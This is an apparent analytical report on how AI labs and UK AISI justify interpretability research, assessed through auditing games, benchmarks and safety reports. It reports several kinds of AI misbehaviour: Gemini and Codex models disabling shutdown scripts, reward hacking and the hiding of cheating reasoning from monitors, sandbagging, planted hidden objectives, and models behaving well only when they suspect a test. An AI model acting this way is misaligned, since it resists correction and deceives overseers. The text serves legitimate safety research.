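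Another project ended early because the easiest method was enough to explain the model's behaviour. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that Gemini was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they stopped without examining its activations. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

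DeepMind's team first tries prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. This preference for simple methods resembles Open Philanthropy's baseline rule, but it applies at an earlier stage.

Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task, but they have a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no signs of progress. It advises researchers who want to continue without a proxy task to extend the limit only once, and to discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

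A strict version of this rule might have ended one of the successful projects the team cites. The project, under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which suggested ways to make models harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have failed if it had begun with a proxy task. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with more freedom because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and says others can treat the two-week limit as a time to check in.

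Nanda has other reasons for the change besides the SAE results. Newer models do things researchers could previously only imagine, and he was particularly impressed when Anthropic used a simple steering vector to stop a model from recognising that it was in a test. His team also sees a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within two to five years, which favours work that produces results soon. The team denies that it made the change to prove its usefulness to Google. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Google would presumably like the new strategy whatever the team's motives.

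### What the team has produced since

The team kept making SAEs after giving them "lower priority." In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for the newer Gemma 3 models. The release was broadly consistent with Nanda's earlier statement that SAEs work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but less well than simpler methods when they know. Outside researchers could use the collection for open-ended searches.

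*A Summary of Recent Work* (Shah and Farquhar, July 2026) reports that the team had helped put probes into Gemini's production defences against misuse. This was the team's main practical result by that summer, and it provided a tool in regular use on a major product, which SAEs had not done. Probes had been the baseline in March 2025, when Smith and colleagues remarked that linear probes took little compute and worked very well. Shah and Farquhar don't report how much misuse the probes catch, how many false alarms they raise or what a black-box monitor would have achieved, so the result's value is hard to estimate.

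Other projects helped researchers inside the company. The team built AI agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models, and several alignment projects have used them to see how a change in training affected a model. In the team's informal updates, Josh Engels and others reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Findings like this could help a developer decide where to intervene, but the agents compare models' behaviour and don't need to examine their internals. Someone who counts only mechanistic interpretability would conclude that the team now does less interpretability work, even if nobody has left.

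Shah and Farquhar say the team "pivoted most of our effort" away from SAEs, which is about the most precise public account of the shift. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability as one of several subteams. In August 2024, Google DeepMind said its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people in total, depending on who is counted, but gave no separate figure for interpretability. The budget and computing power for interpretability aren't public either.

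A team can change its research agenda completely without changing its budget, for example if ten people stop building SAEs and start building probes. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind cut the team's budget. The list of *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* includes an advertisement for applied interpretability researchers that appeared before the negative results. The advertisement also suggests the team was already moving towards applications when it published those results.

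### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days after DeepMind's team announced its strategy, Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal the team had given up in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He compared pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but a programmer who doesn't know why it works won't know when it will fail. Since AGI will probably differ from today's models, Gao wants knowledge that will carry over to it.

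Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but he would get it from measures of how well they understand the model. For example, researchers can write down what they think a feature means, replace its real activations with the ones their explanation predicts, and check whether the model still works. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can devise, so for now the field has to use weaker ones.

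He sees rapid progress on the weaker ones. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to work with an existing model.

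In his talk *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025) responded to DeepMind's team by defending research driven by curiosity. He gave the example of Galileo, who impressed the Venetian Senate by using his telescope to show it distant ships. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, whose laboratory has received several Open Philanthropy grants, thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

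A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised his text. The revised story is less of a challenge to DeepMind's strategy, since Galileo had an important question and took much less than ten years to make observations that bore on it. But a funder who demanded a practical task would still have paid only for using the telescope to spot ships.

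Both sides accept that a few failed tests can't settle the value of basic research. How much they should count depends on how often a method that will eventually matter loses when it is new. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs will prove a major advance. If they will, each test today still has a 60% chance of going against them, and if they won't, the chance is 90%. After four independent failures, the odds are

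(0.6 / 0.9)⁴ ≈ 0.20,

and the probability falls to about 16%. If the overlap in authors and tasks makes the four tests worth only two independent ones, it falls to 31%. But someone who thinks that good young methods also lose 90% of the time should stay at 50%, however many tests fail.

Evidence on whether SAEs underperform because they are new is limited. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better at probing, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Fourteen months is a short time, though, and designs may have improved since. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page, mentions a reply to *AxBench* with the claim in its title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering. If SAEs underperform because they are new, newer designs should trail the baselines by less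 each year, which a funder could check.

The two sides are also closer on funding than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team says that some of the field should keep working on reverse-engineering, but that an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. This claim about marginal returns depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

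How soon the funder needs a result also matters. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah, who leads the wider safety team, says the team often plans three months to five years ahead. A foundation that expects AGI in 20 years has more reason to back Gao than a company preparing its next model does, although DeepMind's team would still want the foundation to ask for intermediate results.

DeepMind's preference for easy methods may become harder to keep within its planning period. The team could explain the shutdown case because Gemini had written down its reasoning. In 2026 Nanda posted estimates of how many steps of arithmetic models can do in a single pass, without writing anything. The estimates were 7.2 steps for a model called Astra and 4.1 for the next best models. He also posted WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well a tool can translate these unwritten steps into text.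 Good results on it could justify including an ambitious method in the new strategy.

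## How Anthropic and OpenAI justify their internal research

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "doubling down" on interpretability and set a 2027 goal for the research. OpenAI made a large public commitment to alignment research in 2023, then disbanded the team responsible for it within a year. Both companies fund this work themselves, so no outside programme officer requires them to specify a payoff metric or a baseline. Outsiders must infer their reasons from essays, papers and safety reports.

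### Anthropic's bet in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists mechanistic interpretability as one of six research directions and calls it a "big, risky bet". The company didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it wanted a portfolio of research that would help across a range of scenarios. Interpretability was meant to fill gaps that other research left.

The main gap was in detecting models that only pretend to be well behaved. If Anthropic's other methods produced a model that passed even very hard tests, including traps that tempt it to misbehave, the model could be either safe or pretending. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

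Some invented numbers show why this is a good argument. Say there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that deceptive and honest models both pass every behavioural test. Passing tells the developer nothing, so the probability stays at 10%. Now add an internal scan that flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the scan finds nothing, the probability of deception falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%,

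and if it raises an alarm, the probability rises to 64%. The scan is valuable even if behavioural tests catch every ordinary fault more cheaply. But if it flags only 20% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to just 8.6%. So everything depends on the detection rate, which is very hard to measure because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models with known answers.

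Anthropic promised to change direction if it saw evidence that other work was more promising, and expected to move resources quickly as it learned which scenario it was in. It didn't specify what evidence would prompt these changes.

### The race and the 2027 goal

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that the work was urgent because interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He would bet strongly on reaching that goal within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

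If these forecasts are right, the scan will arrive three to nine years after the systems it is meant to examine. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field. He also supported export controls on chips, partly because a lead of one or two years over China could give interpretability more time, though even two years would be shorter than the gap. He said partial success would still help, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose.

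Anthropic's nearer goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei gave no number to go with it.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability," Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pointed to the company's scientific progress. It had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun tracing circuits. But he thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them. He also admitted that a complete list of concepts and circuits wouldn't by itself reduce any risk. As evidence of practical use, he cited an experiment in which teams had to find a problem planted in a model.

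Amodei also wanted interpretability to stay separate from training. He compared it to a test set, the data that researchers hold back so they can check a model on examples it hasn't learned from. If a developer trains a model until the scan looks clean, the scan is no longer an independent check. Even consulting it too often during one training run leaks information into training. This makes the return on interpretability harder to realize, because each time a developer uses the scan to improve a model, the scan becomes less useful for judging that model.

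Amodei also made a commercial argument that some businesses can't use AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and that in areas such as mortgage lending the law may require an explanation. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in such industries, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability. The same month, Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools.

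These customers may not want the research that safety teams need, though. A bank needs to know the reason for a particular decision about an applicant, while a safety team needs to find problems that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic could make money from explaining individual decisions without getting much closer to finding those unknown problems.

### The auditing experiment

In March 2025 Anthropic described training a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught it about a set of 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged there, and another favoured a style of naming variables that Python programmers normally avoid. The model learned to please the reward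 models instead of the user, and the researchers then trained it to conceal this when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The API team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the missing data alone may explain why it failed. Some of that data described the biases outright, so a team could have found the answer by searching documents without examining any activations. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have needed to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. There was also only one API team, so its failure could have been chance. If exactly three of the four teams were going to succeed regardless of access, the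 API team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time.

SAEs did help, because the features for the hidden objective were active even during innocent conversations. But the researchers had trained their SAE on the invented documents too, which an auditor facing an unknown problem might not be able to do.

One of the most striking methods was black-box. The researchers had trained the model to keep its secret when it spoke as the assistant, so they had it write the user's next message instead. The simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. When they asked the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% of samples revealed such information. Neither method requires access to the weights, but both require more control over the prompt format than a public chatbot allows.

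The experiment showed that skilled people with good access could find one well-hidden problem, but it didn't measure how much of their success came from interpretability.

### Repeating the game with AI auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers replaced them with AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

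They found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence than the human game gave because they could compare many attempts by the agent, though they had also used the game to develop it.

SAEs had mixed results on an open copy of the hidden-objective model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same kind of objective in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Two methods that had got the original model to reveal its objective, simulating the user and continuing a third-person description, failed almost completely. One SAE feature was active on exactly the words where the model exploited a bias, such as an unnecessary decimal place or an unwanted film recommendation. In the ordinary model, the same feature mostly responded to technical text, including chemistry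 terms. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they weren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

White-box methods did worse than other methods in the largest comparison, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. In each run, an AI agent with ordinary chat access and one extra tool made ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

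With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text with no chat format. Two other black-box tools with helper models reached 53.2% and 51.6%. White-box tools did worse than these, and whether they helped at all depended on how the researchers had made the target.

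| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Within 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A tool can make an auditing agent less successful by wasting its time. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

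SAEs had one clear success, on a model that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools with helpers. Goodfire had released these SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B.

How the models were trained also helps explain the black-box tools' lead. The lead was largest on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and a tool that asks a model to continue plain text is well suited to drawing out such documents. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. *AuditBench* is therefore strong evidence against relying on the white-box tools of early 2026, but little evidence that black-box tools will catch a model that hides its behaviour well.

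*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted medical biases and finds that black-box audits succeed more often on models that put their bias into words (a rank correlation of 0.79). A benchmark made up mostly of such models will therefore favour methods that rely on what models say. In the same experiments, the auditor saw interpretability results alongside the model's ordinary answers, because anyone with access to activations could also prompt the model. A buyer would want to know how much the white-box tool adds to prompting alone.

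### What would count as meeting the goal

In *AuditBench*, the two best white-box tools each improved on chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. That is a majority, but it does not show that the tools can "reliably detect most model problems", because a tool that raises the success rate on a behaviour from 10% to 20% has improved on chat and is still unreliable.

A scan that catches 90% of the faults on a list would meet the goal as written, but it would fail at its purpose if the other 10% were the dangerous ones. A red-teaming agent that Anthropic built for auditing Claude 4 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, mainly by holding hundreds of probing conversations. One reader of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* was most concerned that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and code rigged to pass tests, which the reader counted among the more dangerous behaviours. The agents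 did find self-promotion, which the reader also considered dangerous.

Then there are false alarms, which *AuditBench* doesn't penalise, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still win. A developer can't ignore them. Suppose a scan checks a new model for 50 kinds of problem and has a 2% false-alarm rate for each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly healthy model is

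1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Staff who get a false alarm on most releases will learn to ignore the scan.

Anthropic has tested its whole pre-release audit for both missed saboteurs and false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test covered only these five models, and the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, and the true false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

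To show with the same confidence that a scan catches at least 90% of some class of problems, Anthropic would need to test it on 29 independently made models with no misses, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If it allowed one miss, it would need 46 models. Anthropic could easily run either test. *AuditBench* already has 56 models, but they share a base model and a few training recipes, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent models would.

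The goal also lacks a baseline. If interpretability could detect most problems in 2027 but a good prompt could detect the same ones, Anthropic would have met its goal and gained very little. A better goal might be that, by the end of 2027, white-box tools will find at least half of the planted problems that the best black-box audit misses, with no more than one false alarm per ten healthy models. Half may be the wrong threshold, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic had met it, and a failure could help Anthropic decide where to put its next researcher.

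Targets in this field are often loosely defined. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify.

### Internal analysis before a release

Anthropic now uses interpretability as part of examining its models. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers studied whether the model behaved well only because the scenarios looked like tests. They found that the model's internal representations of a scenario being fake had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Anthropic reported these findings in the model's system card.

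Simpler methods could have done part of this job, because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Anyone reading the transcripts could see that suspicion, but not how the model would act without it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure that the model believes them, whereas steering acts on the suspicion directly. Of the uses of interpretability described in Anthropic's system cards, this is probably the strongest example of it adding something that simpler methods couldn't.

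The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 offers a weaker case for a return on interpretability research. A judge could identify the reckless actions from transcripts alone, and the model's internals added evidence that it recognised them as transgressive. That could affect the remedy, because a model that doesn't know a rule needs different training from one that knows it and breaks it. Counting this as a return would require evidence that Anthropic trained its next model differently as a result.

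Anthropic's formal risk arguments changed too. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* points out that the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk used no interpretability or other white-box methods. This gap mattered because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations wouldn't make obvious. In its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included interpretability among the evidence behind its alignment assessment.

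### What METR concluded in October 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The company supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training process, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability would contribute mainly to the assessment, as one kind of evidence among others, so in these documents it is far from settling whether a model is misaligned.

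The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had also raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

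That bears directly on the 2027 goal, although the reviewers were judging Anthropic's evidence as a whole. If interpretability could already detect most problems reliably, it would be odd for a reviewer to base the conclusion on what the models can't do. That reason will no longer apply once models become capable enough. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can also do more without writing out their reasoning, so the need for evidence from inside the models is growing as the deadline approaches.

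Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its own conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's account of an experiment can judge whether the conclusion follows, but can't easily tell whether a different probe would have produced a different result.

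### OpenAI's plans in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, so its deadline was also 2027. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research and to check that AI partly with automated interpretability, which would search the AI's internals for signs of problems.

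In May 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. They scored each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would be active and comparing the predictions with the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. This was a clear numerical measure of progress, but it measured understanding rather than safety, as did Chris Olah's 2021 count of reverse-engineered neurons.

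In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, including work on interpretability. Individual grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. No research result seems to have driven that decision. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. The best-known resource pledge in the field is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI spent, and even weaker evidence of what it spent on interpretability, which was only one part of the plan. OpenAI continued interpretability work elsewhere in the company, and in June 2024 it published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4.

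### Personas, sparse models and written reasoning

OpenAI's later work falls into three lines, with quite different prospects of a return.

The most practical result from studying a model's internals came in June 2025. Researchers had noticed that training a model to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's team used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after this training, and found features that seemed to represent characters, or "personas". One of these features was active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better.

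The discovery suggested that the feature could give early warning of misalignment, because in some cases it became more active before OpenAI's behavioural tests detected any. A baseline comparison should look for this kind of gap. However, a small amount of further training on good answers largely restored the model, and a developer could have tried that without examining the model's internals.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also train models in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. Gao bases his case for ambitious interpretability partly on the small circuits they found in these models. Such a model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so it won't replace a commercial chatbot soon. OpenAI funds the work to gain knowledge and to have the option of using these methods later.

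The cheapest approach is to read what the model writes down. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought, and that this worked much better than looking only at its actions. Models sometimes wrote that they planned to fake a test. But when the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to leave them out and kept cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. Amodei proposed much the same rule for interpretability.

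When OpenAI published the sparse models in November 2025, it gave a reason for pursuing both mechanistic interpretability and the reading of models' written reasoning. It argued that reading written reasoning is useful now, but that relying on it alone would be brittle because it may not stay useful. Mechanistic interpretability is much less useful today but could in principle explain a model's behaviour more completely. This is a sensible reason to hedge, but it doesn't establish how large the hedge should be, and OpenAI hasn't published how it divides staff or computing power among the three lines of research.

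How OpenAI divides its resources between reading models' text and reading their activations should depend on how quickly written reasoning is losing its value. Neel Nanda estimated in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra could do more arithmetic without writing anything down than the other models. If written reasoning keeps losing its value, OpenAI has a reason to move resources from text to activations, and it could set in advance the arithmetic score at which it would start.

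OpenAI describes reading a model's chain of thought as a form of interpretability, although this is a black-box method. If OpenAI ever reports an "interpretability" budget that includes this work, the figure won't be comparable with one for circuit tracing at Anthropic. Including OpenAI's contribution to the UK government's Alignment Project would make the comparison harder still, since that money supports many kinds of alignment research.

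### Judging one's own research

Despite their different emphases, Anthropic and OpenAI both expect behaviour to become less trustworthy as models improve, and both want evidence that training hasn't contaminated. Anthropic treats interpretability as the likeliest way to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe. It also gives a date and a commercial motive. OpenAI relies more openly on models' written reasoning for now and presents mechanistic work as insurance. Google DeepMind's team, which looks for practical problems and tries easy methods first, falls between the two.

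All three companies also stand to gain or lose from their findings. A scan that showed its models were safe would help a developer sell them, while frequent alarms would delay its products. Researchers who have spent years on a method may want it to succeed, and Anthropic has a small financial stake in the field through its investment in Goodfire.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's own interpretability researchers have the expertise but aren't independent by this standard, because Anthropic pays their salaries.

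This doesn't mean the research is dishonest. Five of the eleven people who wrote *AuditBench* work at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers on the original auditing game, and they published a result that made Anthropic's favoured methods look bad. But being candid about a benchmark is easier than being candid about a model due for release next week, and outsiders see only the results a company chooses to publish.

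In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the reviewers of the August report didn't have. An evaluator with that access could plant problems in a few dozen models, give half of Anthropic's auditors the white-box tools and the other half only black-box tools, and publish each group's detection and false-alarm rates before the end of 2027.

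## How government institutes and programmes choose what to fund

Governments also employ evaluators whose salaries don't depend on an AI developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before release and has its own interpretability researchers. In the summer of 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme of about £30 million, and the White House asked US federal agencies to support interpretability research. Officials in both countries have to justify this spending to the public, and it is often harder to test whether they have met their stated goals than to test the research itself.

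### Research inside the UK institute

According to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also looks for solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. This last criterion comes close to a test of marginal return, because it excludes work that a university or a developer would do equally well. But UK AISI doesn't attach weights or sums of money to these factors, so they don't determine, even roughly, how many researchers interpretability should get.

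UK AISI is interested in interpretability because its job is to test models. A test for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly. The institute's *Why we're working on white box control* points out that sandbagging can look exactly like an honest mistake, even when the model has written out its reasoning. It also raises the concern that future models may reason in a form that nobody can read.

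By mid-2026, a Model Transparency team led by Joseph Bloom was doing this work. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes the team's task as keeping tests and monitoring reliable while models become less transparent, using both white-box and black-box methods. Because the task is to solve a problem rather than advance a particular method, the team could stop using interpretability and still do its job.

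Most recruits would earn an advertised salary of £85,000 to £95,000, and the institute would add about £12,800 each in pension contributions. A team of ten would therefore cost about £1 million a year before computing power and other overheads, as much as the largest standard grant from the Alignment Project.

### What the institute's own tests found

UK AISI's researchers first told two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. White-box probes detected this extremely well in the smaller model on simple tasks, where a black-box monitor struggled. Both monitors did worse with the larger model and on harder tasks, partly because models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks and the probes couldn't easily distinguish these from sandbagging.

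The institute's blind game with five models was a harder test, and the blue team misclassified most of them. The red team had taught its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, which defeated the black-box methods (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Probes did better, but they raised false alarms over harmless quirks that the red team had planted, such as a habit of using double negatives.

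Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. It restored every sandbagger's full performance but sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now.

The result complicates the case for interpretability. Probes beat the black-box baseline, but for developers who can train the model, training is a stronger baseline, and it doesn't require understanding what the model is doing. Training's advantage might not last, however. The red team built its sandbagging models to perform normally when given a password, and their performance may be easier to restore than that of a model that started underperforming without being built to. Training also needs correct answers, which testers may not have for problems beyond human ability.

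Taylor and colleagues say they can't give reliable detection rates because they had ten models, including five from a practice game, and only one blue team. UK AISI has published no rule for how such results should affect the team's budget. The 2026 job advertisement still listed probes and sparse autoencoders among the methods recruits might use.

### What the Alignment Project wanted from interpretability

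UK AISI's alignment team, a separate group, ran the Alignment Project. The project's research agenda covered many subjects, including interpretability, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The interpretability agenda had four parts.

| Area | An example of what UK AISI wanted to know | What an answer could be good for |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | Must a model use particular internal mechanisms whenever it deceives? | Monitoring a model that lies convincingly |
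| Future models | Do current methods still work when a model has superhuman concepts or reasons without words? | Deciding which methods to keep developing |
| Interventions | Can researchers stop a model from noticing that it is in a test? | Tests that show how the model normally behaves |
| Bad contexts | Does a model contain enough information to construct the situations in which it would act maliciously? | Finding those situations before users do |

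UK AISI's alignment team chose problems by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looking for missing steps. The team thought that without this approach, researchers would concentrate on problems that were theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on.

When a developer trains a model through debate, honest answers could win on average across the training questions, yet the model could still behave badly in situations that never came up in training. If an interpretability method could extract these situations from the model, the developer could add them to the training. That would be valuable even if most of the network remained unexplained, and UK AISI likes the problem partly because researchers can work on it without reverse-engineering the whole network.

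Open Philanthropy's baseline rule favours methods that beat simpler ones today, while UK AISI's approach favours methods that a future safety argument would need, even if they don't work yet. The risk in UK AISI's approach is that a step the argument needs may prove impossible. A funder could reduce that risk by asking for a safety case with two alternative routes, so that the argument doesn't depend on one unproven tool.

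The Alignment Project's organisers said they had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. This is another argument about marginal returns, since neglected areas may still have good projects that nobody has funded. Interpretability as a whole does not obviously fit this aim, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work on it. But UK AISI knew of no earlier work on many of the agenda's specific questions, including whether interrogating a model while monitoring its activations would catch more lies. An applicant could therefore still argue that a particular interpretability problem was neglected.

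### From 800 applications to 60 awards

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage of applications: relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants had 500 words to explain their idea, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. Under the original timetable, reviewers had one week to apply the criteria.

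UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants could spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the programme. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals, and each of the programme's funders could also score them by its own criteria. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners, which were at most 7.5% of the applications.

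None of the five criteria required a comparison with a simpler method. UK AISI also did not ask applicants to show that the work depended on its money. It did ask this of applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project. According to UK AISI's *Grants* page, that fund is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

UK AISI normally pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and checks each final report against the agreed outcomes. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that grantees haven't done. However, as with Coefficient Giving's hiring conditions for Resolution, grantees can meet their milestones even if their methods fail. That is reasonable for exploratory research, which ought to produce some failures, but UK AISI would need a further test to decide which methods deserve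 a larger grant.

UK AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 funded projects were for interpretability. The three it highlighted are about an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of rules and incentives, and making training more predictable. None is mainly about examining the internals of existing models, but three projects are too few to infer much about the other 57.

Individual awards are also hard to classify. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced a two-year grant funding five researchers to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. The interpretability agenda includes this subject, but researchers can also study it by changing the test and watching what the model does. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced two awards for trustworthy AI that came through Canada's own research programme, so they probably shouldn't be counted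 as British spending.

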